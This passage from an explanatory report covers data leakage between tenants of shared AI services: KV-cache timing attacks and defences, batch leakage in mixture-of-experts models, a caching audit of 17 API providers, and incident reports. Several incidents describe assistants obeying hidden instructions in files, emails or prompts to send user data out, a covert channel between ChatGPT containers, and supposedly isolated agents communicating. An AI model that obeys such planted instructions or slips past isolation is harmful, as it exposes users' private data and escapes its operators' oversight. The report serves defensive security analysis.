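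In the security test, an attacker with unlimited guesses recovered none of the tokens the system had marked as sensitive. The attacker could still infer 2.2% of them exactly and 6.4% approximately from the surrounding text. Any sensitive token the detector missed was exposed. Even with "410" correctly hidden, Firm B might be able to confirm that somebody had sent a passage about a bid for the manufacturer, which would itself be useful information.

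CachePrune could also leak information in a way that ordinary prefix caching doesn't. A passage's keys and values depend on everything before it, so those saved from Firm A's prompt may carry traces of the memo that came earlier. By default, the system recalculates the quarter of a reused passage's tokens that depend most on earlier text, and keeps the rest unchanged. The wording of Firm B's answer could therefore vary slightly with Firm A's secret, as in the experiments with secret numbers. Wu and colleagues tested what attackers could learn by detecting reuse, but not what they could learn from the answers.

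### Hiding the time saved

An operator can also let every tenant use the whole cache but delay the fast replies. In Isonomy, a request that matches another tenant's text waits until it would have been ready without the match, and the chip does other work in the time saved. Sun and Xiao measured an attacker's advantage on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. On eight chips, Isonomy reduced the advantage from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07, at which the attacker would be right about 53.5% of the time. The system kept up to 98% of the throughput of unprotected sharing.

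*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) delays replies only after someone has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive opening. This works against an attacker who reconstructs a long prompt token by token, but the first few requests are answered without delay and, as with SafeKV, Firm B may need only those.

Delaying one tenant's reply doesn't hide the saving from other tenants. If a match frees the chip early, the requests queued behind it finish sooner, and the attacker may have sent some of those. Isonomy relies on tenants being unable to detect one another's load, and its tests on three commercial services found no sign that they could. On other servers, tenants can detect it. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes an attacker who stays within ordinary rate limits and detects a match from the progress of a few short requests sent around it. The paper also proves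 that the benefit a tenant gets from other tenants' text is at most proportional to the leakage the operator allows. If the operator allows no leakage, it can still save computing time, but its tenants can't receive faster answers.

### What happens on a busy server

Most laboratory attacks run on machines with little other traffic. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (September 2026), Abu Bakar tested the KV-cache timing signal on a live vLLM server with real users and added varying amounts of artificial traffic.

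The signal weakened as soon as steady extra traffic began. Abu Bakar measured the signal as the average gap between fast and slow replies divided by their typical spread. This ratio fell from 0.78 with no added traffic to 0.21 with two extra clients, and the experiment detected no further change with four or eight. The server still reused the cache, but queueing delays varied so much that they hid most of the time saved.

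A larger experiment measured how often an attacker would correctly tell a cached prompt from an uncached one:

| Share of the test that overlapped with added traffic | AUC | Right after one test | Right after nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 18% | 0.586 | 63.9% | 80.9% |
| 61% | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Nearly 100% | 0.574 | 58.4% | 69.9% |

Intermittent traffic hid the signal better than constant traffic did, possibly because the attacker compares two requests. A burst of work may delay only one of them, whereas a constant load slows both. The last column is a calculation that assumes nine independent tests with a majority vote. A real attacker would struggle to run nine independent tests, because the first request puts the guess in the cache.

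These results weaken earlier claims about timing attacks on short prompts. The server ran a small model and accepted at most 4,096 tokens, so a match could never save much time. In Sun and Xiao's experiments, requests sometimes queued for seconds. Without any defence, their attacker could not detect a match of 2,048 tokens but almost always detected one of 16,384. An attacker on a busy server may therefore miss a short question about the bid but still detect that somebody has loaded a particular set of long documents.

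The study provides little evidence about PROMPTPEEK, an attack that deliberately fills the queue and uses the order of replies. Abu Bakar's two trials with SGLang, the software that PROMPTPEEK attacked, were inconclusive because another heavy workload was running on the same hardware.

Abu Bakar argues that load is not a defence, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period. The victim's text must still be in the cache by then. Chu and colleagues list cache lifetimes of about five to ten minutes for OpenAI and Anthropic, an hour by default for Google's Gemini, and hours to days for DeepSeek. With a five-minute cache, an attacker who waits until night can learn only about people who are also working then, as lawyers on a large deal often are. If the cache lasts for days, the attacker could test at 3 a.m. for something that Firm A sent at noon. The attack requires tenants to share a cache,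 and the main commercial services now restrict sharing to a single account or part of one.

### Requests in the same batch

Serving software also combines requests from different tenants into batches, which the chip processes together. In a standard model, the calculation for Firm B's request still doesn't use the numbers from Firm A's, but in some designs it does.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. In a variant called expert-choice routing, each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch, up to a fixed limit. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and it scores Firm A's two tokens at 0.9 and 0.5 and Firm B's token at 0.6. It picks Firm A's first token and Firm B's token. If changing a figure in Firm A's memo raises the 0.5 to 0.7, the expert picks both of Firm A's tokens and leaves out Firm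 B's, which may change Firm B's answer.

In 2024, Hayes and colleagues showed in a toy experiment that one user's request could alter another's answer in this way. Yona and colleagues then used the effect to recover a victim's prompt from a small two-layer model. Their attack needed expert-choice routing, repeated requests in the same batch as the victim's, and a predictable rule for breaking ties between tokens. Ordinary customers can't choose their batch, and most language models use token-choice routing instead. If the software also sets no limit on how many tokens an expert can process, one tenant's tokens can't displace another's.

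Later research turned from accidental leaks to sabotage. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes the earlier leaks as real but inefficient, and shows how someone who designs a model's architecture could build in a much faster connection between requests. The attacker must persuade an operator to run the altered model, which is unlikely at a company that builds its own models but more plausible at a small provider that downloads a model and runs the code that comes with it.

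Such a provider can reduce the risk by using its own trusted code for a standard architecture and loading only the weights from the download. If it needs the unusual architecture, it can batch each tenant's requests separately, but it then loses much of the saving from sharing a model.

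## Audits and incident reports from live services

Laboratory attacks can show that a shared cache leaks, but a tenant also needs to know whether the service it pays for uses one. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested this at 17 companies that sell access to models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests. They ran the tests from outside the companies in September and early October 2024.

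### Timing a live service

The researchers used two accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker", and compared two kinds of request:

1. The victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times. The attacker account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers timed the first token of the reply.
2. The attacker account sent 5,000 entirely new letters, and the researchers timed that reply too.

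Nobody else would send the same random letters, so if the first kind of request was consistently faster, the service must have kept something from the victim's prompt and used it for the attacker's.

One fast reply could be luck, so the researchers collected 250 times of each kind and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. Let F₁(t) be the share of replies to the first kind of request that began within time t, and F₂(t) the share for the second kind. The test statistic is

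D = max over t of [ F₁(t) − F₂(t) ]

If 70% of responses of the first kind begin within 200 milliseconds but only 20% of the second kind do, D is at least 0.5. Without a shared cache, D should be close to zero. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if a D that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, D must be at least about 0.28 to meet that threshold.

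The researchers tested for caching within a single account, then between two users in one organisation, then between two unrelated customers. They moved to the next stage only if they had found caching at the previous one. A test of a chat model cost at most $8.44.

The audit detected caching at 8 of the 17 companies, and unrelated customers shared a cache at 7 of those. The table shows the widest sharing for each model. Average precision measures how well response time separates the two kinds of request, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

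| Company | Model | Widest sharing detected | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1.00 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.90 |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.84 |
| Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.80 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 0.79 |
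| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 0.71 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 0.86 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 0.84 |

OpenAI appears twice because it kept organisations' caches separate for its chat model but not for its embedding model, which converts text into the lists of numbers that search software compares. A law firm that indexes its files with such a model sends it every document it wants to search, so the embedding model was a bad place for a shared cache. Customers therefore have to ask a provider whether organisations' caches are separate for each model they use.

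OpenAI's embedding model also gave slightly different results when it replied quickly. Each number in the embedding differed from its usual value by roughly 0.0001 or less, possibly because the cache stored its contents at a lower numerical precision. An attacker might therefore detect a cache match from the output alone, even if the service delayed fast replies to hide it.

### What the audit could miss

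Gu and colleagues tried to rebuild prompts one token at a time, as PROMPTPEEK did in the laboratory, but never recovered anybody's prompt. Over the internet, they could not reliably detect a single extra matching token. Their accuracy was fairly stable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell toward chance for very short ones. They thought a known form with a few blanks, like the one in the example of the two law firms, might be an easier target.

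A negative result from this audit is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek's replies listed how many tokens had matched its cache, yet the timing test found no difference. A large service can also spread requests over many machines with separate caches. If only one in five of the attacker's requests reached a machine that held the victim's text, the true value of D could not exceed 0.2, and the audit would usually miss the sharing. The audit's count of seven companies is therefore a minimum. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which is among the nine companies where the audit detected no caching. The paper discloses this and describes the same procedure for all 17 companies.

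The researchers told the companies in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI ended the sharing in its embedding model. Few studies of isolation have changed real services so directly. The method did not require access to the companies' code.

### What providers promise

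Gu and colleagues also checked some companies' statements about caching. In 2024 the documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic described a cache shared within each organisation, and the timing tests on their chat models showed the same. DeepSeek promised a separate cache for every user, and the counts of matching tokens confirmed this.

The main commercial services now limit cache sharing. If the services enforce these limits, they are enough to separate two rival firms, but they may not separate Chen from Ana inside Firm A. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company in this position create separate organisations for different groups of employees. Firm A could give the deal team its own account without waiting for the provider to change anything.

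Promises about training are much harder to check. Microsoft applies its rule about access lists in Copilot Tuning. Atlassian, which makes the workplace programs Jira and Confluence, tells customers that its AI features don't use their data to train language models or expose it to other customers. Response times can't test a promise about training, but a customer could put an invented record in one account's files and ask for it from another account. An answer containing the record would prove a leak, but its absence would be only weak evidence against one, because a model can learn something and still not write it when asked.

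For most of what providers promise, then, tenants have to rely on the provider's word and on reports of things going wrong.

### A reply left in the queue

In the best-documented incident, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. It traced the fault outside the language model, to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a temporary store.

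Requests to the store shared a pool of connections, and each connection returned its replies in order. Suppose a lawyer at Firm A opens a list of conversations and closes the page at once:

1. The server has already asked the store for Firm A's list.
2. The server cancels the request before it collects the reply.
3. The connection goes back to the pool with Firm A's list still waiting in it.
4. A lawyer at Firm B makes an unrelated request, which uses the same connection and collects Firm A's list.

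The leftover reply was usually the wrong type of data and caused an error, but when the type matched, the server accepted it as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, and the mix-ups became common enough for people to notice.

OpenAI investigated further and found that the same bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email addresses, the last four digits of card numbers and expiry dates. OpenAI believed that extremely few subscribers' details had actually reached someone else. It worked with the library's maintainers to fix the bug, notified the affected users and added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who asked for it.

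That last check is the most useful part of the fix for other operators. The original design relied on the connection to return the right reply. The check compares the owner of the data with the owner of the request, so it would also catch a different bug with the same effect.

### Isolated containers with a shared service

By 2026 ChatGPT could run programs and read a user's email, which created more ways for data to leak. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a closed environment meant to have no contact with other users' containers. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at the security company Check Point, led by Alexey Bukhteyev, described a way for two containers to exchange messages.

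OpenAI did not want containers to download extra software packages from the open internet, so it provided packages through an internal service that all containers could reach. A container could attach notes to a package, and every other container could read them. The researchers wrote a note from one account's container and read it from another's moments later. They could also split larger data across several notes. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes them calling the result "a shared clipboard". In Lampson's terms it was a covert channel, since nobody had designed the notes to carry users' data.

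To use the channel, an attacker also had to get an instruction to the victim's assistant. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant one: in a prompt that the victim pastes, in a shared conversation, or in the settings of a custom version of ChatGPT. When the victim then asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, read the attacker's command from the package service, carried it out and left the result there for the attacker to collect.

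The demonstrated attack retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account. The published evidence is a proof of concept, although TechRadar's headline makes it sound as if this happened to the public. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the package service out of use, and the channel had closed by the time Check Point finished its report.

The attack only worked because the model obeyed a planted instruction, which let the attacker use the victim's permissions, and the package service carried the data across accounts. OpenAI can remove a service completely, but it has acknowledged that the problem of planted instructions is unlikely ever to be fully solved. If Firm A connects its document store to an assistant like this one, its protection depends on closing every route by which data could leave.

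That is difficult, because Check Point had found a different route out of the same environment six months earlier. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a single malicious prompt could send a user's messages and uploaded files from the container to the public internet. The evaluation organisation METR also reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another.

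Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that Grok Bot exposed the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a chief executive, in his company's Slack. The agents involved shared one cloud computer. Everyone concerned worked for the same company, so a service that separated only its customers from each other would have treated them all as one tenant.

### Three reports about Rovo

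Three reports about Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, differ greatly in what they establish about tenants.

PromptArmor, a security company, hid instructions in a file. When a user uploaded the file and asked Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, to organise some tickets, Rovo followed the hidden instructions and sent data out. The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian thanked it and gave it a case number. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published the flaw more than two months later.

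The Hacker News (2026) describes a similar attack by another researcher, who extracted a private access key from Confluence after the victim clicked once. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July, and the researcher received a $6,000 reward. In both attacks, Rovo could reach only what the victim was allowed to read. The attacks would let an outsider steal Firm A's memo through a lawyer at Firm A, which is serious, but they did not break the separation between Firm A and Firm B.

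The third report, from 24 September, does concern that separation. A Reddit user claimed to have found Rovo sessions belonging to other users and tenants and to have run code inside them, and blamed simple configuration mistakes. If the claim is true, this flaw is the worst of the three, because an attacker would not need the victim to upload or click anything.

The evidence for this claim is also the weakest. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) lists the flaw as critical, but its analysis is a machine-written summary of the Reddit post, not independent confirmation. It lists no fix and no confirmation from Atlassian. The claim contradicts what Atlassian tells its customers about isolation and should count as an allegation until Atlassian or another researcher confirms it.

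### When a model admits to a leak

Sometimes the only evidence of a leak is the model's own output. In an unverified report from September 2026, screenshots appeared to show Instinct, an AI personal assistant, revealing another user's information. It was impossible to tell from the screenshots whether the information belonged to a real person or the model had made it up.

An assistant saying that it leaked data does not prove that it did. A model normally has no access to the server's logs, so it can't look up where a name or a figure came from. If a user asks, "Did you just show me somebody else's data?", the model may apologize whether or not anything leaked, because an apology is a plausible reply in both cases.

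Suppose a model generates an admission of a leak in 90% of the cases where one occurred and in 60% of those where none did. An admission would then multiply the odds of a real leak by only 1.5, so a user who had put the chance at 1% would raise it to about 1.5%. A denial would be more informative, because it would divide the odds by four. These rates are invented, and a user has no way to know the real ones.

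Checking the information with its supposed owner gives much better evidence, but rival tenants can't easily do this. If the assistant tells Firm B that a competing bidder will pay up to $410 million, Firm B would have to ask Firm A whether the figure is right. Firm A could not answer honestly without giving away its ceiling, and it would learn that Firm B had the number. Only the operator can resolve the question quietly, and only if it kept a record of which documents were in the model's input when it wrote the answer.

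Another complaint about Instinct was easier to assess because the data belonged to the person complaining. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* records that Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, disconnected the assistant from her Google account and received a summary of her emails three hours later. Vo said the connection was off but Instinct had kept copies for later searches. The last stored email reportedly dated from before the disconnection, which fits her explanation. Nothing reached another user, but the same design would be a problem at Firm A if Ben left the deal team and his assistant kept its copies of the bid memo.

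### Which part failed

The table groups the cases by the part that failed. One case is ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack in which a malicious email made ChatGPT's research agent send information from a user's inbox to an outside server, according to eSecurity Planet.

| Failed part | Incident | Found or reported by | What reached the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | ChatGPT's research agent obeys a malicious email (2025) | Radware | Inbox data, in a demonstration |
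| Model behaviour | Rovo obeys instructions hidden in a file (2026) | PromptArmor | Data the victim could read, in a demonstration |
| Retrieval or permissions | Instinct uses stored emails after losing access | Claire Vo | Nothing |
| Sandbox | ChatGPT containers share a package service (2026) | Check Point | Gmail data, in a demonstration |
| Sandbox | Grok Bot agents share a cloud computer (2026) | Ancell | A chief executive's real bank data |
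| Cache or session handling | ChatGPT returns another user's stored data (2023) | OpenAI | Real chat titles and payment details |
| Cache or session handling | Seven companies share prompt caches (2024) | Gu and colleagues | Timing signals from test prompts |
| Cache or session handling | Rovo sessions open to other tenants (2026) | A Reddit user | Unconfirmed |

In both cases where real data clearly reached the wrong people, the fault was in how ordinary software and machines were set up. This fits the experiments on separated contexts, where much of the remaining risk lay in credentials, logs and memory software. None of the incidents involved one customer's adapter being used to answer another customer, or an answer whose wording varied with a hidden secret. The public record contains only leaks that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show that these two kinds are rare in practice.

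People notice at once when they see a stranger's conversation title, but nobody at Firm B would notice that the advice to bid $415 million depended on Firm A's memo, and Firm A would never see the advice. Even in the 2023 incident, OpenAI discovered the exposed payment details only because it was already investigating the exposed titles.

Researchers also have reasons to look for bugs that are easy to demonstrate. They can prove the theft of an access key with one screenshot and can earn $6,000 for it. Showing that a model recommends a certain price in 30% of its answers instead of 5% takes many requests and a statistical argument, and a company might not accept the result as a bug. Researchers who find a bug tend to look in the same place again, as Check Point did with ChatGPT's containers. A product with many published flaws may simply have attracted more attention than its competitors.

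Companies also have some control over the public record of flaws. A flaw that a company finds and fixes itself may never become public, and PromptArmor published its report after Atlassian had stopped replying.

Reports like these also have no denominator, such as the total number of requests, so they can't be used to calculate how often leaks happen. Ten known leaks in a year could be all the leaks in ten billion requests or a tiny fraction of the real number. The 1.2% figure from 2023 is unusually precise, but it covers possible exposure during nine hours of one incident and doesn't give a yearly rate. The audit by Gu and colleagues does have a denominator, but it counts companies, not leaks, and its results describe services as they were in 2024.

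Operators that plant marker strings in each tenant's files, as suggested in the section on output filters, could produce better figures by publishing both the number of matches and the number of answers searched. That would give a rate, though only for copied text.
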